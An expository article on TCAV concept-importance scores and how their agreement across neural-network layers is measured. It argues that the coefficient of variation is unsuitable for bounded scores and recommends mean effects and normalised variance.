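# Measuring how consistent concept-importance scores are across the layers of a neural network

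## What a concept-importance score is and why it changes from layer to layer

Concept-based explanation methods describe what a trained neural network responds to using ideas people already have, such as "striped" or "red", whereas older methods point to pixels. Many of these methods give a numerical score for how important a concept is to a class, such as how much "striped" matters when an image classifier outputs "zebra". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the best known of these scores, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*.

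TCAV produces a separate score at each layer of a network, and these scores often disagree. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) scored the concept "striped" at several layers of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. At one late layer the concept supported the classes "tiger" and "leopard", while at earlier layers those classes seemed insensitive to it. An analyst who tested only one layer would therefore have reached a conclusion that depended on the layer chosen. Researchers have proposed several statistics to measure how well such scores agree, and interpreting them requires some knowledge of how scores are computed and what a difference between layers can mean.

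### Layers and activations

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes the numbers produced by the previous layer, combines them using weights learned in training, and usually applies a simple non-linear function to the results. A common one is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative number with zero. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and $m$ activations mark a point in an $m$-dimensional space. A photograph of a zebra is therefore a point in one space at the third layer and a point in a different space at the fourth. The end of the network produces one number per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit.

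Cutting the network after any layer $l$ splits it into two functions. The first, $g_l$, maps an input $x$ to its activations $a_l = g_l(x)$, and the second, $h_{l,k}$, maps those activations to the logit of class $k$. The logit $h_{l,k}(g_l(x))$ is the same for every choice of $l$, but the TCAV score can differ.

### From example images to a score

The analyst first collects a set of examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of random examples. The concept need not be one of the network's classes, and the sets can be small. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept to study the class "dumbbell". Captum's *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model*, a tutorial for an open-source library of explanation methods, uses 120 pictures each for "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted".

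The analyst runs both sets through the network up to layer $l$ and trains a linear classifier, which uses a flat boundary to separate their activations. The vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing to the concept's side, is the concept activation vector (CAV), written $v_{C,l}$ for concept $C$. The classifier's accuracy on examples not used in training is the concept-detection accuracy. High accuracy shows that the layer encodes the concept, but not that the rest of the network uses it. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) treats encoding and use as separate questions with different tests.

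The test for use is a derivative. For each input $x$ of the class, the analyst computes how fast the logit changes when the activations move a very small distance along the CAV:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h_{l,k}(a_l+\epsilon\, v_{C,l})-h_{l,k}(a_l)}{\epsilon}=\nabla h_{l,k}(a_l)\cdot v_{C,l}$$

Here $\nabla h_{l,k}$ is the gradient, the list of the logit's rates of change with respect to each activation. A positive value means that a small step in the "striped" direction raises the "zebra" logit for that photograph. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which the value is positive:

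$$\text{TCAV score}=\frac{\text{number of class-}k\text{ inputs with a positive derivative at layer }l}{\text{number of class-}k\text{ inputs}}$$

The Captum tutorial tests the concept "striped" on 50 photographs of the class "zebra", using GoogLeNet, an older image classifier. It averages gradients along a path instead of taking the gradient at one point, but the counting is the same. Compared with one set of random images, "striped" scores 1.00 at all three layers tested. Compared with another set, it scores 0.98, 1.00 and 0.98, where 0.98 means 49 of the 50 zebra photographs.

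The score ignores how much the concept changes each zebra's logit. A score of 0.9 means that the concept raises the logit for nine zebras in ten, whether by a little or a lot. Kim and colleagues noted that magnitudes could be used instead of counts, and Captum reports both. In the second comparison, the magnitude at the first of the three layers is about 1.8 times that at the next, although the count is slightly lower. Two layers with similar counts can therefore differ considerably in how strongly the concept affects the output.

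### Why 0.5 means "no effect"

A linear classifier will find some boundary even between two sets of random images, and the resulting CAV will have a TCAV score, just as a meaningful CAV does. Kim and colleagues named this as a pitfall of their method. To interpret a score, one has to know what scores meaningless CAVs usually get.

The neutral score is 0.5, not 0. A score of 0 means that a step along the CAV raises the output for none of the inputs and ordinarily lowers it for all of them, which is a strong negative effect. If the analyst swaps the two sets, so that the random images count as the concept, the CAV points the opposite way, every derivative changes sign, and a score of $s$ becomes $1-s$ (as long as no derivative is exactly zero). In the Captum output, for example, "striped" scores 0.98 and the random set opposite it scores 0.02. When both sets are random, the choice of which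 one counts as the concept is arbitrary, so over many pairs $s$ and $1-s$ turn up equally often and average 0.5. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) also gives 0.5 as the score expected by chance for a random direction.

The null score is the average TCAV score of CAVs trained on random examples. A concept favours the class if its score is above the null score and counts against the class if its score is below. From here on, a concept's "direction" means which side of the null score its score is on. Kim and colleagues took the null score to be 0.5 and tested against that value with a t-test, typically over 500 trainings of the CAV. Nicolson and colleagues measured the null score by training CAVs on pairs of random sets, usually 30 CAVs at a time. They called a concept meaningful only if its mean score differed from the random mean at a significance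 level of 0.01. Their null scores were often very close to 0.5.

Measuring the null mean is safer than assuming it is 0.5, because the symmetry argument depends on how the random sets are paired. For example, *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) compares one fixed random set with a series of others. Because the fixed set is always on the same side of the comparison, its peculiarities may not cancel out, and the average may not be 0.5. The study defines a concept's effect as its mean score minus the null mean, which corrects for any such shift.

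Describing a score of 0.5 as "no effect" is imprecise. A concept that raises the output for half the zebras and lowers it for the other half also scores 0.5, however strong those effects are, and Wenkmann and Garreau more carefully refer to no consistent effect. Schnoor and colleagues point out that a derivative of zero is not positive, so a class whose output does not change at all along the CAV gets a score of 0, the same as a class whose output falls for every input.

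### Layers, runs and models

A score for one concept and one class can vary over three kinds of repetition, and each has its own name here.

Cross-layer consistency is how closely the scores agree between layers of one trained network. Run-to-run stability is how closely the scores at one layer agree when the analyst retrains the CAV on new random examples. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a practitioner may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another, even though the network is the same. Cross-model consistency is how closely scores agree between separately trained networks, such as the GoogLeNet and Inception V3 classifiers that Kim and colleagues examined side by side.

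All three sources of variation occur together in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, which has 20 runs per concept, two layers per network, and three network designs (ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 and ViT-B/16). A single measure of spread over all those scores would mix the three sources, so it would not show whether the layers disagreed or the runs were noisy. What counts as a run also varies between studies. In the melanoma study, each run draws new concept examples and new random ones, whereas Nicolson and colleagues kept the concept examples and changed only the random set.

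The literature often groups these kinds of variation together. For example, *ICON decomposition* (2026) lists two kinds of instability: shifts in the scores after small changes to the concept's examples, and disagreement between adjacent layers of one network. The shifts are a weakness of the measurement. Disagreement between layers may also be a measurement weakness, or it may correctly show that the network treats the concept differently at different depths.

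### Good reasons for layers to differ

Networks build up complex features from simple ones, so a concept may matter early, late or throughout. In GoogLeNet, Kim and colleagues found that the texture "striped" influenced the "zebra" score in earlier layers, while a concept for race had a stronger signal for "ping-pong ball" in layers nearer the output. Concept-detection accuracy was high for colours at every layer and rose with depth for objects. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes, however, that shallower layers may represent some concepts better. In a melanoma classifier, Nicolson and colleagues found that accuracy for "dark corners" and "dark borders" dropped in later layers, probably because both concepts depend on position in the image.

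CAVs with the same label can also represent different things at different layers. Nicolson and colleagues generated images that push a network's activations as far as possible along a given CAV. For "car", the images from earlier layers of ResNet-50 contained square, box-like shapes but nothing recognisable as a car, while those from later layers contained whole sections of cars. An early-layer score for "car" therefore concerns something like boxiness, and need not equal a later-layer score that concerns car parts.

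A concept's influence can even switch between positive and negative from one layer to the next. The same researchers built Elements, a set of synthetic images of coloured and textured shapes, and trained a small network on it. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next. Concept-detection accuracy was above 93% for shapes at every layer they used, and above 96% for "striped" in the ResNet-50 test, so badly learned concepts are not an obvious explanation for either disagreement.

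Some jumps in the score between layers come from arithmetic alone. Suppose that only a linear step separates a layer from the output, so that the logit is $w_k\cdot a_l+b_k$ for some weights $w_k$ and constant $b_k$. The gradient is then $w_k$ for every input, so the derivative along the CAV is always $w_k\cdot v_{C,l}$, and either all the inputs count as positive or none do. In *E-TCAV*, Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) state as a theorem that the score of a single CAV at such a layer is exactly 0 or 1. An average over runs can still be, say, 0.7, but this is the share of runs in which the sign was positive and doesn't measure how many zebras respond. A rise from 0.8 at one layer to 1.0 at the last may therefore carry no information about the concept.

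Nicolson and colleagues leave such layers out of their main ResNet-50 experiments for this reason. The same problem weakens one of their other examples. In the melanoma classifier, also a ResNet-50, the concept "ruler" scored above the null score at one layer and below it at another. The second layer was the block they exclude elsewhere because no non-linear step follows it.

The choice of linear classifier also affects the score. Aslam and colleagues scored "necktie" for the class of people without blonde hair in DenseNet-121, another image network. With a support vector machine, a classifier that depends mostly on the examples nearest the boundary, the mean scores at three successive layers near the output were 0.99, 0.52 and 0.45. When they instead computed the CAV by subtracting the average of the other activations from the average of the concept activations, the score was 1.00 at all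 three layers. The network had not changed, so the fall to 0.45 came from how they estimated the direction. They attribute much of the reported variability of TCAV to this choice. Their result is a good reason not to assume that every difference between layers reflects the network, but it does not explain the differences that do come from the network's own processing.

### When two CAVs have the same effect

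Could CAVs at two layers ever be the same thing in two guises? Nicolson and colleagues made the question exact. Let $f$ be the part of the network that maps activations at an earlier layer to activations at a later one. Let $u$ be the CAV at the earlier layer and $v$ the CAV at the later layer. The two are layer-consistent if adding $u$ before $f$ always has the same result as adding $v$ after it:

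$$f(a+u)=f(a)+v\quad\text{for every activation vector } a$$

They proved that non-zero vectors of this kind exist if and only if $f$ has the form

$$f(a)=p(a)+Ma+b,\qquad p(a+u)=p(a)$$

where $M$ is a non-zero matrix, $b$ is a constant and $p$ is periodic along $u$: it returns to the same value after each step of $u$, as a wallpaper pattern repeats. Their proof differentiates the condition and integrates the result. There is also a shortcut. Choose any matrix $M$ with $Mu=v$ and define $p(a)=f(a)-Ma$ (the constant can go into $p$). Then $p(a+u)=f(a)+v-Ma-v=p(a)$, so $p$ is periodic. In the other direction, substituting the form into the condition gives $v=Mu$, which also shows that the linear term has to be non-zero along $u$ in particular.

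A purely linear $f$ meets the condition, since a constant counts as periodic. Real networks put non-linear functions between layers, and a single ReLU is enough to break the condition. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the ReLU's output by 1, adding 1 to $-0.5$ raises it by 0.5, and adding 1 to $-3$ leaves it at 0, so no single step in the later layer matches all three changes. The researchers do not claim to have ruled out that a network could in principle approximate a function with the right periodic part, but they think it unlikely that the period would fall exactly along a CAV.

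The theorem concerns the effects of vectors, and it would be a mistake to conclude from it that TCAV scores must differ. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla h_{l_1,k}(a)\cdot u=\nabla h_{l_2,k}(f(a))\cdot J_f(a)\,u$$

where $l_1$ and $l_2$ are the earlier and the later layer, and $J_f(a)$ is the matrix of first derivatives of $f$ at $a$. The earlier layer's score is thus the score one would get at the later layer by using the direction $J_f(a)u$, which can change from input to input, in place of the fixed direction $v$. The scores are equal whenever the two directions give a positive derivative for the same number of inputs. That is a far weaker condition than layer consistency, and a concept that helps nearly every zebra can meet it easily.

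To see how far real CAVs are from consistent, Nicolson and colleagues measured the consistency error, the length of the gap between the two sides of the condition:

$$\left\|f(a_{l_1}+u)-(a_{l_2}+v)\right\|$$

They did this for "striped" in ResNet-50, with the penultimate convolutional layer as the later layer. Each step was typically 1% of the average length of the activation vectors at its layer, to keep the altered activations close to ones the network normally produces. They kept the earlier CAV and tried several candidates for the later vector.

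For a lower bound, they adjusted the later vector by gradient descent to make the error as small as they could. For an upper bound, they used random directions and CAVs trained on random images. The optimised vector had the lowest error, though it was still above zero. The random baselines had the highest errors, and the ordinary "striped" CAV was in between. Letting the length of the later step vary did not substantially change the smallest error they could reach.

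The optimised result is more informative. For any single image, some later vector brings the error to zero, so an error that remains after optimisation means that the step along the earlier CAV affects different images differently and no one later vector can reproduce it. Different starting points for the optimisation led to nearly identical errors, which suggests that no better vector exists. The middle position of the ordinary CAVs shows that "striped" at one layer is more closely related to "striped" at the other than chance would give. Nicolson and colleagues speculate that the two CAVs represent different components of the concept. The test is compatible with this but cannot establish it, since part of the ordinary CAV's error may be run-to-run noise.

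Agreement between layers is therefore a hypothesis about the model that sometimes holds, and a good explanation need not show it. Aslam and colleagues found that scores in the last block of a network mostly agreed with those at the penultimate layer but differed more in earlier layers. In *ExECG* (2026), a study of models that read heart traces, the concept "atrial fibrillation" scored above 0.5 at every layer, which the study interprets as stable reliance on that concept. Others treat agreement as a goal. *GCAV* (2025) presents a method for reducing the spread of scores across layers and treats a lower spread as greater stability. Reducing the spread is an improvement if it was noise. If the network treats the concept differently from layer to layer, evening out the scores removes information and may reduce faithfulness, the match between an explanation and what the output depends on.

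### An example table

The scores below are invented TCAV scores of four concepts for the class "zebra" at four layers of one imaginary network. They don't include run-to-run noise, and the null score is 0.5 at every layer.

| Concept | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| striped | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| dotted | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| zigzagged | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
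| blotchy | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

At every layer, "striped" favours "zebra" and "dotted" counts against it, with scores equally far from the null score, which means "no effect". "Zigzagged" stays at the null score throughout. "Blotchy" counts against "zebra" at layers 1 and 2 but favours it at layers 3 and 4.

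## Standard deviation and coefficient of variation

The simplest way to measure cross-layer consistency is to compute the spread of a concept's scores across layers. *GCAV* uses three statistics for this: the standard deviation (SD), the coefficient of variation (CV) and a range ratio. The SD is a sound choice, apart from some limitations when applied to layers. The CV and the range ratio divide by the size of the scores, which is a problem when the neutral score is 0.5.

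### Definitions and a worked example

Let $s_1,\dots,s_n$ be the scores of one concept for one class at $n$ layers, and let $m$ be their mean. If the analyst has trained the CAV several times at each layer, each $s_l$ is itself an average over those runs, which Wenkmann and Garreau call the multi-run score. The standard deviation is

$$\text{SD}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n}(s_l-m)^2}$$

For "striped" in the example table, the mean is 0.85 and every score is 0.05 away from it, so the SD is 0.05.

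Many textbooks and programs divide by $n-1$ instead of $n$. Dividing by $n$ measures the spread across the layers the analyst scored, while dividing by $n-1$ estimates the spread of a larger population from a random sample. The smaller divisor corrects for the fact that values in a sample lie closer to their own mean than to the population's. It makes the SD larger by a factor of $\sqrt{n/(n-1)}$, which is 15% for four layers and 41% for two. The Python library NumPy divides by $n$ by default, while R and the Python library pandas divide by $n-1$, so two analysts can correctly report different SDs for the same scores. The figures below use the divisor $n$.

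The range is the highest score minus the lowest. The other two statistics are ratios:

$$\text{CV}=\frac{\text{SD}}{m},\qquad \text{range ratio}=\frac{\max-\min}{\max}$$

For the example table, the results are:

| Concept | Mean | SD | SD with $n-1$ | Range | CV | Range ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| striped | 0.85 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.10 | 0.059 | 0.111 |
| dotted | 0.15 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.10 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
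| zigzagged | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| blotchy | 0.50 | 0.158 | 0.183 | 0.40 | 0.316 | 0.571 |

The range depends only on the highest and lowest layer scores. Adding a layer can raise the range but never lower it, so ranges are hard to compare between networks with different numbers of scored layers.

The range ratio is one minus the ratio of the lowest score to the highest. If scores cannot be negative, it lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 whenever one layer has a score of 0, regardless of the scores at the other layers. A single CAV can easily give a score of 0 at a layer with only a linear step between it and the output. *GCAV* reports range ratios as high as 1.576 for ordinary TCAV scores. Its formula cannot produce values above 1 from these scores, so they must come from another calculation, perhaps division by the mean.

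### Limits of the standard deviation

The SD is in the same units as the score. An SD of 0.05 means the share of zebras with a positive derivative typically differs from its average over the layers by about five percentage points. "Striped" and "dotted" have the same SD, as they should, because their scores are mirror images around 0.5.

The SD does not depend on the order of the layers. *Inequality Measurement for Bounded Variables* (Permanyer, Seth and Yalonetzky, 2025) lists this property, called anonymity, as a basic requirement for measures of inequality. It makes sense for people, since inequality does not depend on which person has which income, but layers do have an order. The "blotchy" scores rise steadily from 0.30 to 0.70. In the order 0.30, 0.70, 0.40, 0.60, their SD would still be 0.158, although a steady rise could reflect a network gradually building up a feature and a zigzag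 looks more like noise.

One statistic that does depend on order is the mean squared successive difference, which Mestdagh (2017), in *Sidelining the mean*, discusses for repeated psychological measurements:

$$\text{MSSD}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{l=1}^{n-1}(s_{l+1}-s_l)^2$$

Its square root is 0.14 for "blotchy" as given and 0.31 for the rearranged scores. This measure should accompany the SD rather than replace it, because it barely increases when scores drift slowly through many layers in small steps.

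The SD also depends on which layers are chosen. Layers 1 and 2 alone give "blotchy" an SD of 0.05, the same as "striped", while layers 1 and 4 give it 0.20. There is no standard choice of layers. *GCAV* points out that ResNet has many more layers than MobileNet, a smaller image classifier, and that a selection suited to one may not suit the other. An SD is hard to interpret unless the layers are listed with it.

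A low SD also doesn't mean an explanation is informative. "Zigzagged" has an SD of 0, the lowest possible, because its score is 0.5 in every layer. A broken method that returned 0.5 for every concept, class and layer would also have an SD of 0.

Finally, scores near either end of the scale have less room to vary. A number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its own square, so the average of the squared scores is at most $m$, and

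$$\text{SD}^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n}s_l^2-m^2\le m-m^2=m(1-m)$$

The SD therefore cannot exceed $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$, and it reaches that value only when every score is 0 or 1. The limit is 0.5 at a mean of 0.5, 0.357 at a mean of 0.85, and 0.218 at a mean of 0.95. *Under my umbrella* (2025), a study of rating scales, shows the same limit in a plot of every combination of mean and SD that twelve answers on a seven-point scale can produce. The points fill an umbrella shape, highest in the middle and zero at both ends.

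With few layers the limit is usually even tighter, and Mestdagh derives it exactly. If two scores both lie strictly between 0 and 1, moving them apart by equal amounts keeps the mean the same and raises the SD. So when the SD is at its maximum, at most one score lies strictly between 0 and 1. For four layers with a mean of 0.85, the largest possible SD is 0.26, from scores of 0.4, 1, 1 and 1.

TCAV scores lie between 0 and 1, so concepts with a strong effect, whose scores are close to either limit, tend to have low SDs for a purely arithmetical reason. An analyst who finds that the most important concepts are also the most consistent has to rule out this explanation first.

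### What the coefficient of variation assumes

The CV divides the SD by the mean because in many kinds of data the spread grows with the mean. Elephants' weights vary by hundreds of kilograms and mice's by a few grams, but relative to their averages the two may vary equally. The CV also has no unit, and multiplying all the values by a constant, as when converting kilograms to pounds, doesn't change it. *GCAV* uses the CV to make comparison across concepts easier.

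Dividing the standard deviation by the mean makes sense if the quantity is positive, if zero means that there is none of it, and if the spread grows in proportion to the mean. TCAV scores are never negative, but they don't meet the other two conditions. A score of zero marks a strong negative effect rather than no effect, and 0.8 does not mean twice the effect of 0.4, because 0.8 indicates a positive effect on the class and 0.4 a negative one.

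Because scores cannot exceed 1, the SD does not stay proportional to the mean. In an ecological study, *Disentangling dispersion from mean reveals true heterogeneity-diversity relationships*, Pellett and Valbuena (2025) write that many researchers wrongly believe the CV is independent of the mean. When a variable has two bounds, its SD is largest for means in the middle of the scale and shrinks towards both ends. Above the middle, the SD falls as the mean rises, and the CV falls more steeply because it divides the SD by the mean.

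Mestdagh shows that the CV suits variables with a lower bound of 0 and no upper bound. For such a variable, the largest SD that $n$ values can have is proportional to their mean, and it occurs when all but one of the values are 0. Dividing by the mean therefore expresses the SD as a share of its maximum, apart from a constant factor that depends on $n$. This makes the CV a sensible correction for incomes or waiting times, but the wrong one for proportions, because they also have an upper bound.

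Psychologists had the same problem when they measured how much a person's performance fluctuates. The CV is common for reaction times, which have no upper limit, and some researchers also applied it to the percentage of correct answers. In *Against coefficient of variation for estimation of intraindividual variability with accuracy measures*, Golay, Fagot and Lecerf (2013) use algebra and simulated data to show that the CV does not work for accuracy, which has two bounds, and that the CV also depends on the number of test items. A TCAV score is the same kind of percentage, calculated over a class's inputs instead of test items.

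### Reversing a concept

The clearest evidence against the CV comes from swapping the concept images and the random images, which turns each score $s$ into $1-s$. The new scores contain the same information as the old ones, so a measure of consistency should not change. The SD doesn't, but the mean becomes $1-m$, and so

$$\text{CV}_{\text{reversed}}=\frac{\text{SD}}{1-m}=\frac{m}{1-m}\,\text{CV}$$

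For "striped", the factor is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and the CV rises from 0.059 to 0.333. The score of 0.333 is also the CV of "dotted", whose scores are the reversed scores of "striped". The range ratio has the same fault and rises from 0.111 to 0.500.

Real scores can give a much larger jump. The Captum scores for "striped" are 0.98, 1.00 and 0.98, with a CV of less than 0.01. The scores for the random images it was compared with are 0.02, 0.00 and 0.02, with a CV of 0.71, even though both sets come from the same three linear classifiers.

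In health economics, a government can report the share of children who are vaccinated or the share who are not, and the choice should not affect which of two countries appears more unequal. Permanyer and colleagues call a measure strongly consistent if it ranks any two distributions the same way in both versions. They prove that a measure has this property only if its value is the same in both versions, so a measure that changes under reversal will rank some pair of distributions differently in the two versions. In the figures *GCAV* gives for GoogLeNet and "zebra", for instance, the CV of "dotted" is twice that of "striped" (0.470 against 0.236), but reversing both concepts would make it about half (0.41 against 0.85).

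Analysts can avoid reversed scores when a concept has a natural positive side, as "striped" does against random images. When the classifier separates two concepts, such as striped and dotted textures, either could be the positive one. More importantly, the CV's asymmetry also affects unreversed scores whenever some concepts favour a class and others count against it. By the CV, "dotted" (0.333) is less consistent than "blotchy" (0.316), although only "blotchy" changes direction.

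The limit on the SD makes this worse. The most widely spread four scores with a mean of 0.85 are 0.4, 1, 1 and 1, which fall on both sides of the null score. Their CV is 0.306, the highest possible for four layers with that mean, but it is still lower than the CV of "dotted", whose scores vary by 0.05.

Dividing by the mean can also create spurious relationships. Suppose four concepts have means of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and each has an SD of 0.05. Their CVs are 0.25, 0.125, 0.083 and 0.063, so a plot would suggest that consistency increases with the score. Pellett and Valbuena found this type of error in published ecological work, which had reported that the number of breeding bird species in parts of Catalonia first rises and then falls as elevation becomes more varied. The number of species also depends on average elevation, and so do the usual measures of variation. When Pellett and Valbuena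 used a measure that removes the influence of the mean, the number of species simply rose with variation in elevation.

### Added constants and signed scores

Adding a positive constant $c$ to every score lowers the CV without changing the differences between layers. The SD stays the same while the mean rises from $m$ to $m+c$, so the CV is multiplied by $m/(m+c)$. Adding 1 to every "dotted" score would cut the CV from 0.333 to 0.043.

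An analyst may reasonably move the zero point of TCAV scores by converting each score $s$ to $2s-1$, which gives a scale from −1 to 1 on which 0 means "no effect". "Striped" then has a mean of 0.7, an SD of 0.1 and a CV of 0.143. "Dotted" has a CV of −0.143, so the two CVs are now equal in size. The CV of "blotchy" cannot be computed on this scale because its mean is 0.

The CV is extremely sensitive when the mean is near zero. If the last "blotchy" score were 0.71 instead of 0.70, the CV on the new scale would be about 65. At 0.69 it would be about −62. This difference comes from a change of 0.02 in one of the four scores, the equivalent of one zebra in 50.

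The problem arises for any score that can be positive or negative, such as the average signed derivative along the CAV, or the difference between a concept's score and the null score, which the melanoma study uses as its measure of effect. Taking absolute values first would avoid the division by zero but would hide changes of direction. For example, the absolute distances of "blotchy" from 0.5 are 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, even though two of the scores are below 0.5 and two are above it.

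### Where the CV works

The CV still works well for explanation scores when it measures the sampling error of a single positive quantity. In *Beyond feature attribution*, Oh (2026) scores how much two features of a data table jointly affect a prediction, beyond their separate effects. In a model of medical charges, for example, smoking and age together may raise the predicted charge by more than the sum of what each does alone. The method replaces the features' values with random draws from the data and averages over $n$ such draws, so the result varies slightly between runs. Oh repeats the calculation 50 times, divides the SD of the results by their mean, and considers the score stable if this CV is below 10%.

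The average of $n$ independent draws has an SD of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the SD of a single draw. If the true score is $\mu$, the CV is $\sigma/(\mu\sqrt{n})$, and taking more draws can make it as small as needed. Oh found roughly this rate of decline across six data sets and several types of model. The CV averaged between 0.4 and 0.6 with 10 draws and was often below 0.1 with 100. Under the square-root rule, a CV of 0.4 would fall only to about 0.13, so the cases below 0.1 must have started lower or improved somewhat faster.

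Oh's 50 results are repeated measurements of one quantity, so any difference between them is an error. A CV of 0.1 means that the error is typically a tenth of the score. Scores at different layers, however, measure different things, and scoring more layers does not shrink their spread towards zero. Even in Oh's setting, the CV is suitable only when the true score is well above zero. Oh's joint effects can be negative, when one feature dampens another's effect, and they should be zero for features that act independently. When the true effect is zero, a tiny absolute error can still give a very large CV.

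A larger study shows how small means affect the CV. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) introduces a score for how well two random halves of a network's features agree on which inputs are similar. The score is a correlation, so it runs from −1 to 1. For each of 170 pretrained image models, Raju computed the score with three different series of random splits and took the CV of the three results. The median CV was 0.75%, but five models had a CV above 5%. Raju attributes this to their middling-to-low scores, which inflate the CV, and notes that their SDs were all below 0.06.

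The explanation is only partly right. A typical model in the study has a score of about 0.72, so a CV of 0.75% corresponds to an SD of about 0.005. The lowest-scoring model got 0.291, 0.287 and 0.297, and its CV is under 2%. Since no model scores lower, a CV above 5% requires an SD of at least about 0.015, roughly three times the typical value. The five models did vary more than the rest, but dividing by smaller means exaggerated the difference. Readers cannot separate these two causes from the CV alone, so a report that includes it should also give the mean and the SD.

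In the same study, the choice of statistic changed a result. Raju trained simple classifiers on random halves of each model's features and tested whether models with a higher agreement score had steadier classifier accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the agreement score had a correlation of −0.34 with the SD of accuracy and −0.17 with the CV. On a set of satellite images, the correlations were almost equal, at −0.69 and −0.68. Accuracy has both a lower and an upper bound, as TCAV scores do, and Raju used the SD for the main analysis.

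### How little four layers can show

Studies often compare only a handful of layers, which is too few to estimate spread precisely. If four scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, the usual 95% confidence interval for the SD would run from 0.57 to 3.7 times the estimate. With the divisor $n-1$, which is appropriate here, the interval would be 0.03 to 0.22 for "striped" and 0.10 to 0.68 for "blotchy". The interval for "blotchy" extends beyond 0.5, the largest SD that a distribution between 0 and 1 can have.

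The two intervals overlap, although "blotchy" has ten times the variance of "striped". With four values per concept, the ratio must be at least 15.4 to be significant at the 5% level in the standard test for comparing two variances.

The CV is no more reliable than the SD, because it divides the SD by a mean that is also uncertain. Leaving out one layer can reorder the concepts. "Dotted" has a higher CV than "blotchy" without layer 4 (0.35 versus 0.29), but a lower one without layer 3 (0.28 versus 0.36).

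Even these intervals are only an illustration, because layers are not independent draws. Each layer works on the output of the one before, and in a ResNet each block adds its result to its input, which tends to keep neighbouring layers similar. The analyst also usually uses the same concept images and class inputs at every layer. If the 50 zebra photographs are unusual, all the scores may be off in the same direction, and the spread between them will not show it.

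The size of this effect is easy to calculate when all $n$ values have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has the same correlation $\rho$. The variance with divisor $n-1$ is then $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$ on average, so a correlation of 0.75 gives an SD of about half of $\sigma$. Run-to-run noise increases the spread instead, so it needs a separate correction.

The layers also don't represent any obvious larger population. A network has a fixed number of layers, so if an analyst scores all of them, the SD with divisor $n$ simply describes the spread of those scores. An analyst who scores only four layers out of fifty seldom picks them at random, and an estimate for the other 46 depends on how smoothly the scores change with depth.

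The same difficulty arises in carbon accounting. *Variation in trends of consumption based carbon accounts* compares estimates of countries' carbon emissions from about five databases that share many of their sources. It concludes that observations so few and interdependent cannot provide a real measure of uncertainty, and it reports the SD relative to the mean only to describe how far the databases differ. Cross-layer SDs should likewise be interpreted only as descriptions of how far the layers' scores differ. With four layers, printing the scores themselves takes hardly more space than a summary and avoids most of the problems.

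### Corrections for a scale with two ends

Two corrections remove the asymmetry of the CV. The simpler one is to subtract the null score from the score at each layer and report the mean and SD of the differences, without dividing one by the other. "Striped" then has a mean effect of +0.35 and "dotted" has one of −0.35, both with an SD of 0.05, so reversing a concept changes only the sign of the mean. "Zigzagged" has a mean effect of 0, which shows that it has no consistent effect despite its perfect SD. If the null score differs between layers, the subtraction also removes that difference from the spread.

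The second correction compares the variance with the largest value it could have at the same mean:

$$\text{normalised variance}=\frac{\text{SD}^2}{m(1-m)}$$

The ratio of the variance to $m(1-m)$, where $m$ is the mean score, is 0 when all the layers agree and 1 when every score is 0 or 1 and both values occur. Replacing each score $s$ with $1-s$ doesn't change the ratio, because the variance and $m(1-m)$ both stay the same. Some authors take the square root, which gives the SD as a share of its maximum.

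| Concept | Mean effect | SD | Normalised variance | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| striped | +0.35 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.140 |
| dotted | −0.35 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.140 |
| zigzagged | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| blotchy | 0 | 0.158 | 0.100 | 0.316 |

"Striped" and "dotted" are now equally consistent, and "blotchy" is less consistent than both.

Researchers in several fields have arrived at this formula. Burdon (2017), in *Coefficients of Variation in Variables with Bounded Scales*, proposes the square-root version as a replacement for the CV. Mestdagh uses the same idea for the relative variability index, which divides a measure of spread by its maximum possible value given the mean. Permanyer and colleagues show that the SD and the CV give the same result once normalised this way, because the division by the mean cancels out. In machine learning, Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating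 Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions Through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, subtract the normalised variance from 1 to measure how stable a feature's importance is across inputs. Applied to layers, their measure would give 0.98 for "striped" and "dotted", 0.90 for "blotchy" and 1 for "zigzagged".

The beta distribution, a common model for quantities between 0 and 1, gives a theoretical reason to divide by $m(1-m)$. Its variance is $\mu(1-\mu)/(1+v)$, where $\mu$ is the mean and $v$ describes how tightly the values cluster. The normalised variance is therefore $1/(1+v)$, which does not depend on the mean. Pellett and Valbuena tested this on satellite-based estimates of the percentage of land under crops at 39,690 places. The normalised variance had almost no relationship with the mean, unlike the SD and the CV. It is not known whether TCAV scores across layers even approximately follow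 a beta distribution, and four layers are too few to tell.

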